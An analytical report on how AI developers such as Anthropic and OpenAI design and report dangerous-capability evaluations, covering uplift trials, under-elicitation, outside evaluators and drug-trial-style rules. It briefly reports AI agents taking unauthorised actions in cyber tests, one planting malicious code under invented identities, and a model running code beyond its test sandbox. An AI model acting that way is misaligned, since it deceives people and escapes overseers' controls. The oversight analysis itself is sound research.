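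The rule is well suited to proving that a model is dangerous, but Amazon's finding of no material uplift in biology is only a null result. With 49 people planning with the model and 90 without it, the study had 80% power to detect a gain of about half a standard deviation on a single measure, or about 0.7 standard deviations if the correction covered 30 comparisons. The study was large enough to support a stronger conclusion. If the ratings on a 100-point measure had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval would extend about seven points either side of the estimate, so an observed gain below three points would rule out a true gain of 10 points.

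### From "no significant uplift" to "cannot rule it out"

The early studies reported whether they had found uplift. RAND and OpenAI did not find any, and according to Gupta and colleagues, neither did a trial with 30 experts that Anthropic ran on Claude 3 in 2024. If a null result is enough to release a model, whoever thinks the model is dangerous bears the burden of proof.

That burden shifted in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out dangerous uplift from Claude Opus 4 and released it with the stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. The company's trial had eight to ten people per group and no significance test. Its small sample counted against releasing the model without those safeguards, as it would under a margin rule. Under the older approach, the company might have called the trial too small to show uplift.

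In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* said the company would treat its new agent as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. About 18 months earlier, OpenAI had used its human trial to argue that GPT-4 offered at most mild help.

By 2026 this had become the default for help with known weapons. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 says the company would put the model in the lower category, CB-1, "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". The February 2026 policy behind the card puts less emphasis than before on ruling capabilities in or out and more on the overall level of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview card. The Mythos 5 card adds that Anthropic may analyse a threshold in less detail once it has the matching safeguards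 in place. That saves effort but leaves outsiders with less evidence about how dangerous the unprotected model would be if someone stole it.

Anthropic did not apply the same default to CB-2, the higher category, which concerns new weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, mainly because the model was weak at original ideas and had poor strategic judgement. It called this conclusion much less clear than for earlier models. In one trial, five teams of three wrote plans with the model, and every plan had critical gaps. But no successes in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%. The experts' descriptions of the plans' flaws were more informative than the count, although Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

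Even so, the company blocked advanced biology research in the public version, Fable 5. The burden of proof has therefore partly shifted for new weapons too, though a formal CB-2 finding still requires positive evidence.

An outside assessment of the next model, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged Anthropic to run larger trials with people and to work with third parties on new tests. The November 2026 exercise for Mythos 5.2 had 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Experts estimated that the work would have taken 15 days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility (system card, quoted in Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic again concluded that the model was below CB-2, and it kept Fable public and Mythos restricted (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude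 Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

OpenAI's latest models, the two GPT-6.2 models, have a "High" rating for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a separate set of tests for "Critical", the level above.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but asks what higher number would have changed Anthropic's decision. If Anthropic had named that number beforehand, readers could work out whether 16 people per scenario were enough to rule it out.

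## Which choices do developers control, and do they under-elicit?

Anthropic decided how many people took part in the Mythos 5.2 exercise, what they had to do, which version of the model they used and how to judge the outcome. An outside evaluator that runs its own test makes some of these decisions. But only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model, and the terms of that access limit everything the evaluator does.

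| Lever | Who sets it in the developer's own tests | Who sets it in tests by an outside evaluator or government institute |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | The developer | The evaluator |
| Token budget, scaffold and tools | The developer | The evaluator, within the access and time it has |
| Removal of refusals | The developer | The developer, unless the model is open-weight |
| Proxy task | The developer, often with contractors | The evaluator |
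| Number of participants or runs | The developer | The evaluator, within its time and money |
| Model version | The developer | The developer |
| Days of testing before release | The developer, through its release date | The developer, and sometimes a government |
| Capability threshold and final decision | The developer | The developer |
| What the public learns | The developer | The evaluator, apart from confidential material |

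Outside evaluators have the most freedom over the design choices that AI tests share with drug trials, and the least over the model version, the testing period and the decision that follows. A drug sponsor has power similar to an AI developer's before approval, when nobody else can obtain the drug. Once the drug is on sale, though, an academic can buy the same pill that patients take. After an AI model's release, outsiders can usually buy access only to the version with safeguards, which may refuse the questions they most need to ask.

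Contractors do part of the work in developers' own tests. For Mythos 5.1, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded a task in which the model designs RNA sequences, and independent experts graded the crop disease exercise. Outside grading makes the scores more trustworthy, but the test isn't independent, because Anthropic still chose which version to test and what score would count as notable.

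### Which version of the model?

Developers save snapshots of a model during training, and may also make a "helpful-only" version that isn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. The helpful-only version seems the right one to test, because refusals hide what a model can do. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for some of its automated biology tests and for its red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

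That choice may have made the model look weaker. The helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic also suspects that it had worse strategic judgement and technical calibration than the final model. Weaknesses in these two areas were among the reasons Mythos 5.1 was judged to be below CB-2. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence. It could have checked whether the choice affected the results by removing the refusals from the final snapshot and repeating some of the expert sessions.

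The system card is also inconsistent about which version Anthropic tested. Anthropic states in the summary of its risk assessment that it ran every evaluation in that part of the card on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it explains that several scores came from the earlier snapshot. The later passage is more specific and probably correct, but the summary alone would mislead a reader.

Outside evaluators' results also depend on which version they test. The first checkpoint (snapshot) of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested did not complete the Cooling Tower range, but a newer one it received later did. An evaluator that wants more time before a release has to start earlier, often with a less capable version. Even if everyone acts in good faith, its report may understate what the released model can do.

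### Trials take longer than releases

METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release and could read the model's reasoning. According to its findings, which Anthropic prints in the card, METR ran three tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also used a source that it could not disclose. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own policy.

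The novices in the Active Site trial worked for eight weeks. In METR's account of that trial, Luca Righetti writes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment. Ten days is enough for automated tests, but a trial this long can't inform the release of the model it tests unless the company waits.

Righetti doesn't think cost is the main obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of building leading biology question sets. Question sets are cheap to rerun, but those used mainly to show that models fall short of experts lose much of their value once models overtake the experts, often within months. The annual costs of trials and question sets are therefore closer than they first appear. He thinks people who can run such trials are much scarcer than money. They have to design and pilot the laboratory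 tasks, get ethical approval, recruit the participants and later search hundreds of pages of transcripts for bad advice.

His solution is to run trials on a separate schedule, about every six months, and use them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each release. Two trials a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million, or about $1.3 million per developer if the three whose models Active Site tested split the bill. To detect a moderate effect, these trials would need more participants than Active Site's did. But Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so doubling the number of participants shouldn't double the price. The estimate of nearly $5 million for a trial of about 400 people is probably too high, because it multiplies Active Site's average cost per participant.

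The plan works only if the developer can respond to a bad result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten safeguards after a trial, though it will have accepted a higher risk for some months. No developer can do that once people have downloaded the model, so an open-weight developer would need to run the trial before release. Righetti adds that safeguards take months to build, and that developers should have them ready before a trial shows they are necessary.

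Developers are partly responsible for the shortage of time, since they set their own release dates. But a company that waits for a trial may lose customers to rivals that don't.

### Access for a government institute

AISI can test a new model before release only if the developer shares it. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that in 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers non-public configurations, internal security information and models at several stages of development. AISI could therefore look for weaknesses while Anthropic still had time to fix them.

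In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AISI for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time AISI had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release.

The timing could look like retaliation. Only weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A company might well prefer not to give its next model to the testers who had found this behaviour.

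But politics may be the better explanation. Later in September, the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In October, the UK government announced that AISI would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". None of these reports establishes why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but they do show that AISI can lose its access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its tests.

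### Who judges the result and who publishes it?

Developers write the policies that determine how they act on test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its policy suggests.

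The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the test. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below CB-2, because that threshold requires a model to replace scarce experts. The two statements are compatible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the first. But someone who learned only that the model had not crossed the threshold would be too reassured.

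Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's reasoning as well as its result. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using material that Anthropic had not made public, and judged in its original review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. The review shows that an evaluator can publicly disagree with a developer it depends on for access.

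### Three comparisons from 2025

The best-known examples of under-elicitation come from *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices.

| Test | Score the developer first reported | Higher score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | 0.51 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.6 (METR) | The tester |
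| A set of cyber tests | 5% (Meta) | 100% (other researchers) | The elicitation |
| An AI research test | About 0.15 (Google DeepMind) | About 0.72 (Google DeepMind) | The number of attempts counted |

Anthropic had also tested Sonnet 3.6 and given it 0.21, which was 0.03 lower than its score for the newer model. METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, a difference ten times as large. Anthropic noted that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman accepts that there may be a good reason for the difference but says Anthropic should have explained it.

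Meta's case is the clearest failure of elicitation. A test that shows 5% when the model can reach 100% can't rule anything out. Stein-Perlman believes that Meta's model was not dangerous, which would make the company's conclusion right, but Meta would have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous model.

In the third case, Google DeepMind recalculated its own score, with no outsider involved, to allow the model several attempts instead of one. Both scores can be accurate, but the higher one better describes what the model can do for a user who can try repeatedly and keep the best result.

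Anthropic once planned to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, reasoning that someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. By 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, it was giving the model a single attempt. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass about 65% of the time with ten attempts, but only 10% of the time with one. A drug reviewer would ask a company to explain a similar change to an endpoint it had already announced.

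Companies also changed how they interpreted their scores. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that models had become too good at LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, for the test to rule out danger. In its report on Claude 4, it said the new models were below the threshold on this test and did not mention its earlier judgement.

These examples show that large under-elicitation happened, but not how often. Stein-Perlman calls them "cherry-picked", because companies published too little for anyone to examine their elicitation systematically. The models involved are also now far behind the best.

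### What newer tests add

Anthropic published much more about its methods for Mythos 5.1 than the companies in these examples had. For the main automated tests of whether the model could help with new biological weapons, Anthropic gives the token budget, the time limit, the tools and the number of attempts. It also addressed one fault on Stein-Perlman's list, that models sometimes give up too early. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic ran every ExploitBench task in two ways, and in one of them software prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped before using its 300 turns.

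Anthropic's scores can also be compared with other organisations' results for the same models.

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Claude Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Claude Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% |
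| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 76.2% |

Most of these differences are within the range expected by chance. Anthropic attributes the Toolathlon gap to runs in which the outside software produced no output, which the leaderboard counts as failures. These comparisons show no sign of a twofold gap like the one between Anthropic and METR on RE-Bench.

However, all of these are commercial benchmarks, on which Anthropic wants a high score. The results show that Anthropic can test its models competently, but not whether it tries as hard when a high score would create problems for the company. An outside run of the biology tests on Mythos 5.1 would be the useful comparison, but Anthropic reports none.

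METR separately tested Mythos 5.1 on AI research, and its conclusions agree with Anthropic's. The model did much better than public Claude models at speeding up the training of a small language model, but remained below expert level on two tests that needed more judgement. This agreement is reassuring, but less so than agreement between two independent assessments would be, because METR relied heavily on Anthropic's information.

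Small details of a test can change how models rank. Anthropic rewrote the software for a set of virology questions so that newer models could use their thinking settings. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version, but Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55 under the new one. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, which seems right. But a developer comparing a new model with its predecessor could make the new one look slightly better or worse by choosing between two reasonable versions of a test.

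### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined Anthropic's decision to place Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. They agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but criticised the evidence in four ways.

They found that Anthropic relied too heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two gave it a 3 on Anthropic's scale of 0 to 4, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. With so few ratings, one more expert could noticeably change the overall result. The disagreement also suggests that the result depended on who asked the questions or what they asked.

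The reviewers also suspected under-elicitation in the RNA task. Anthropic gave the model two hours, a graphics processor and a million tokens (about $50 at the public price). The people who set the human baseline had two to three hours, and the reviewers valued such work at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Wages and tokens alone give a ratio of 6 to 15, so the reviewers may have allowed for other costs, such as the processor.

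Equal cost is a fair basis for comparing a model with a person, but an attacker has no reason to stop spending at that point. Ten million tokens would cost $500, which many people could afford. The reviewers more usefully suggest that Anthropic show how the score changes as the budget grows.

Anthropic ran a longer version of the task, with 24 hours and two million tokens, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But this version also gave the model eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. The improvement could have come from the extra tokens, the extra time or the reports, and nobody can tell which without a run that changes only one of them.

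More effort on this task might not have changed the decision. Mythos 5.1 had already passed the lower of the task's two benchmarks by beating at least three-quarters of the human participants, and one of its eight runs predicted the sequences' properties better than the best human. Anthropic treats such skill as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. It based its decision mainly on the experts' view that the model had few original ideas and poor judgement, so the small number of experts is the more serious weakness.

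The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for adding no automated CB-2 test since late May, although its models had improved. They were highly concerned that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, when METR had provided one for AI research. Outside specialists had helped to run and mark Anthropic's biology tests, but the reviewers wanted a third party to see all the evidence, ask questions and publish its own conclusion. This request seems reasonable because the decision rests heavily on opinion.

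Anthropic had acknowledged part of the problem in the card, where it described the weaknesses of the helpful-only version and said it was working to fix them in future testing. The November exercise for Mythos 5.2 was also a step towards the larger trials the reviewers wanted, though it may not have been a response to them.

### Weak testing without a motive

People who gain nothing from a low score also test models weakly. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It measured how far the tested models were behind the best public model at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year.

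The true gap may be smaller, because most papers don't give the date of their tests and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Either way, the academics were usually not testing the best model available. They also reported their settings poorly. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had switched the reasoning on.

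Gringras and Salahshoor mention publication delays and limited access to models as possible causes, though they didn't test these, and they don't accuse anyone of bad faith. They also illustrate how small shortcomings in testing can add up to a large underestimate of a model's ability. If nine separate settings each preserve 95% of the ability, 63% remains, and if each preserves 90%, only 39% remains. This assumes that the losses are independent, but in practice a good setting can partly make up for a poor one.

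Some testers limit a model on purpose. AISI keeps a low token cap and a simple scaffold so that its time horizons stay comparable, and says this understates what models can do. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

Developers can also restrict a model's tools for safety. Anthropic found that a model with an unrestricted tool for opening web pages could use outside services to run its own code beyond the test's protective barrier, so it limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic made this change for Humanity's Last Exam, a commercial benchmark on which it wanted a high score, and a weaker tool could only lower that score.

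Only some of these explanations apply to developers. An academic may be unable to afford the best model or may have to wait a year for publication, but a developer has its own model from the start and pays only the running cost. Lack of time or the difficulty of the work can often explain why a developer tests weakly, but lack of access can't. Anthropic writes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "challenging and error-prone" even for expert researchers who have used such models extensively.

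### What would show intent?

The most direct evidence of deliberate under-elicitation would be internal messages showing that staff knew of a stronger set-up and avoided it because they feared the result. Without such messages, outsiders have to look for patterns. A developer's elicitation might get weaker as its models approach a threshold, or the developer might test the same model harder when a high score would help sales than when it would trigger restrictions.

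The 2025 RE-Bench case does not fully match either pattern. METR had already got a much higher score from an older model, so Anthropic had reason to think a better method existed. But Anthropic openly stated that the scores were not comparable, and a difference in set-up could explain the gap.

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 allows a partial check of the second pattern, because Anthropic describes both kinds of test in one document.

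| Test | Purpose | Token limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA design | Biological risk | 1 million | 2 hours |
| RNA design with earlier reports | Biological risk | 2 million | 24 hours |
| Virus shell packaging | Biological risk | 2 million | 24 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | General ability | 1 million | None given |
| ProgramBench with a team of five agents | General ability | 1 million per agent | None given |
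| ProgramBench with a lead agent and helpers | General ability | 1 million per agent, with no limit on the number of helpers | None given |

The biology tests give a single agent at least as large a budget as Humanity's Last Exam does, but Anthropic describes no teams of agents for them. It did let several copies of the model work together on ProgramBench, where the model rebuilds a piece of software without seeing its code. The team of five reached a given score twice as fast as one agent, and the lead agent with helpers got the highest final score. Anthropic also ran most of its general benchmarks at the model's maximum effort setting, but gives no effort setting for the RNA task.

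There are innocent reasons for this. Rebuilding a large program takes much longer than the RNA task, which people finish in an afternoon, and is easier to divide among several workers. Anthropic also accepted lower scores on some commercial tests by leaving the public version's safeguards on. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Anthropic reported both scores, which it would not have done if it cared only about impressive numbers. It ran the cyber tests with the safeguards off.

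Repairs to faulty tests are another sign of effort. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in a physics benchmark because the originals were ambiguous or contained errors. It plans to drop a biology test in which the model designs DNA fragments that evade screening, partly because the marking may reject valid designs and accept useless ones. Better marking might have raised the model's score. But Anthropic also doubts that the test measures whether the designs would work in a living cell, which better marking wouldn't fix.

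The card therefore contains differences in effort that need explaining, but no good evidence that Anthropic deliberately held back. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible, which is evidence against the idea that developers generally test weakly. Anthropic could answer much of the remaining question about Mythos 5.1 by giving the RNA task to the same team of five agents and publishing the score.

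## Which rules from drug trials would help?

Drug sponsors used to have much of the freedom that AI developers have now. Over several decades, journals, funders and regulators took away some of their choices and made them disclose others. Most of these rules are meant to stop companies from claiming a benefit their drug doesn't have, so some would work badly for dangerous capability assessments, where the company hopes to find nothing.

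### Registering the plan in advance

Researchers who register a trial state publicly, before they know the results, which outcome, or endpoint, will decide whether it succeeded. Without registration, someone who measures ten outcomes can present the best-looking one as the one they always meant to study.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large trials from before and after registration became normal. It covered 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

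| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Placebo as the comparator | 60% | 64% |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the 25 trials could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate.

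Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall, because other things changed too. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute helped run nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Endpoints also became more demanding. By a rough count of the trials Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the earlier 30 used a surrogate such as blood pressure or artery width as the main outcome, compared with 4 of the later 25. The change in endpoints explains only part of the fall, because the success rate also fell among trials that counted events such as heart attacks and deaths, from 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards.

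Another weakness is that eighteen of the later trials had begun before the public registry opened in 2000, so their investigators registered them partway through. Very large trials often find no benefit anyway, and in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 had a significant result in favour of the treatment. Registration probably reduced false claims of benefit, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

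An AI developer that wants to find little dangerous capability can drop a test that its model passed, or count one attempt instead of the planned ten, without having to search for its best-looking outcome. Registration would also expose these changes if the plan named the tests, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous.

The plan for an AI test should be less rigid about elicitation than a drug trial's plan is about dose, because testers who find a better scaffold halfway through should use it. A registered plan could set a minimum token budget and a minimum set of tools, let testers exceed both, and require an explanation if they fall short.

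Registration also needs someone to enforce it. Major medical journals began to refuse unregistered trials in the early 2000s, and drug companies need those journals to reach doctors. AI developers publish their own system cards without a journal, so a regulator, large customers or the law would have to require registration.

### Reporting how the test was run

CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, dates from 1996. It leaves every design choice to the sponsor but helps readers see what the sponsor did. It requires a diagram that accounts for every participant. In the heart trials, the share of reports with such a diagram rose from 5 of 30 to 14 of 25, which still left 11 well-funded trials without one.

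The closest AI equivalent is STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for chemical and biological question sets and similar automated tests. Under its 28 criteria, a developer should state, for example, which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on and how it elicited the model's abilities. It should also state which scores would rule a danger in or out, and whether it chose them before running the test. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can satisfy it by fully describing a bad test. It also leaves out uplift studies.

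Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven. None fully described its elicitation, gave an example question, or stated which results would have proved its conclusion wrong. Reed and colleagues picked companies that already disclosed more than most, so the typical report was probably worse.

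One of their examples shows how an unexplained choice of test format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, so a reader of its report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the result, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended version.

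A report can also omit a human comparator. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, since most companies at the time reported only one or the other. In its tests, GPT-4o and o1 answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. Those scores alone would have made the two models look equally risky, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

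*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is the closest equivalent to CONSORT for uplift studies. Its 33 guidelines include naming one main outcome in advance, justifying what the control group receives, recording how much each participant actually used AI, and disclosing any support from a company whose product is being tested. Nobody has yet checked whether studies that follow the guidelines are better.

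### What the EU asks of developers

A drug regulator can influence a trial before it starts because it can refuse the drug if the sponsor uses an unacceptable comparator or endpoint. But this power did not prevent the lopsided doses in the antipsychotic trials, and regulators themselves accept many surrogate endpoints.

The nearest AI counterpart is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Thirteen independent experts drafted it, and developers can voluntarily sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

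| Lever | What the Code requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | A report of how scores compare with human baselines, "where applicable" | What a control group should have |
| Elicitation | "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" | The token budget and scaffold |
| Proxy task | "external validity" | Which task, and what would show that it predicts harm |
| Participants or runs | "internal validity" and "reproducibility" | How many |
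| Time for testing | "at least 20 business days" for most risks and methods | When a shorter period is enough |
| Outside evaluators | Tests by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", with two exceptions | Which evaluators, since the developer appoints them |

The Code is strongest on elicitation. Developers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to each risk, and must give testers the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also provide enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores. These requirements address most of the faults in the elicitation cases from 2025. The Code also allows twice the ten business days that METR had with Mythos 5.1.

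"State-of-the-art" is useful because the standard rises as methods improve, but someone has to define it. Government institutes have begun to supply the detail. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) treats elicitation experiments as a step in running an automated test, and the UK has published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Outsiders can also check some of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's wording with what eight developers had reported about their own methods.

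The Code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it has searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model's scores must be no higher than the reference's, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. This second exception saves pointless work on weak models, but it could let small increases add up over several generations, as in biocreep. The Code reduces that danger by requiring a wide safety margin in the comparison. It also requires the reference model to have passed a full assessment, unless that model was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025.

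Developers must describe their elicitation to the AI Office, give it at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and state the conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found no such conditions in any of the three reports. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### What US states require

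California's SB 53 makes the developer publish its findings directly. The developer's transparency reports must cover the results of catastrophic risk assessments and the involvement of any outside evaluators, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The law firm ZwillGen notes that only large developers must include these items, that summaries are enough, and that a system card can serve as the report.

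Under these requirements, a developer has to report what it concluded, but not what the control group had, how many tokens the model could use, why the developer chose the task or how many people took part. The same is probably true in New York, since California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical requirements apart from audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

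*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues for independent checks, quoting the warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient" from an expert report commissioned by California's governor. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2025 draft of SB 53 included annual outside audits from 2030. The final law does not require these audits.

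From 2028, Illinois will require audits of frontier AI developers that are more independent than many drug trials. Auditors may have no financial interest in the developer beyond their fee, which can't depend on what they find (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). They can also see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

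However, *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors check whether a company has followed its own safety framework. If the framework lets the company release a model whenever a study of 25 people per group finds no significant uplift, an auditor could confirm that the company complied. If the framework says only that the company "may consider" further tests, the auditor has almost nothing to check. The audits will restrain design choices only if companies write specific commitments into their frameworks, such as a minimum token budget or a maximum tolerable uplift. But the prospect of an audit also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

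### Independent testers and shared funding

Independent testing limits more of the choices that can sway a result than any reporting rule does, because someone else picks the comparator, the task and the sample. Its record in medicine is encouraging, though it depends on who controls the design. At least 23 of the 25 later heart trials had some industry money or free drugs, but 21 of those 23 found no significant benefit. A public institute was closely involved in most of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that company funding biases results less when the company doesn't run the trial.

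Government institutes could play the same role for AI if they had a right to test models, which the UK's AISI lacks. Outside evaluators can also set a better example by disclosing what they tested. In one pre-release assessment, SecureBio stated which of two checkpoints it had tested and at what effort setting. These details matter whenever the released version differs from the tested one.

An evaluator that depends on one developer for its next contract has a reason to please that developer. If developers instead paid into a common fund and an independent body chose the evaluators, no single company could punish an unwelcome finding by withholding work. The Active Site trial came close to this arrangement, since an industry body and a philanthropic funder paid for it.

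But pooling would cancel out the companies' interests less well than it might in medicine. Rival drug companies want each other's products to lose, whereas AI developers may all prefer a trial that finds little, because one alarming result could bring new rules for everyone. If only companies controlled the fund, they could therefore keep choosing small studies and very hard tasks. The trial could at least test each company's model in a separate group, which Active Site did not do. A dangerous result would then implicate a particular model, and rival developers would have less reason to want the result hidden.

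### The rules that need reversing

Random assignment, registration and graders who don't know who had the model are useful whichever result a company wants. Other drug trial rules are useful mainly because they make it harder to claim an effect, which helps the developer when the test is for danger.

| Drug rule | What it prevents in medicine | What it does in a test for danger | A version for AI |
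|---|---|---|---|
| A strict significance test | Lucky results that look like benefits | Clears more dangerous models | Make the developer exclude a stated level of uplift |
| Correction for many outcomes | Advertising the one outcome that looked good by chance | Hides real gains | Require every main measure to stay below its limit |
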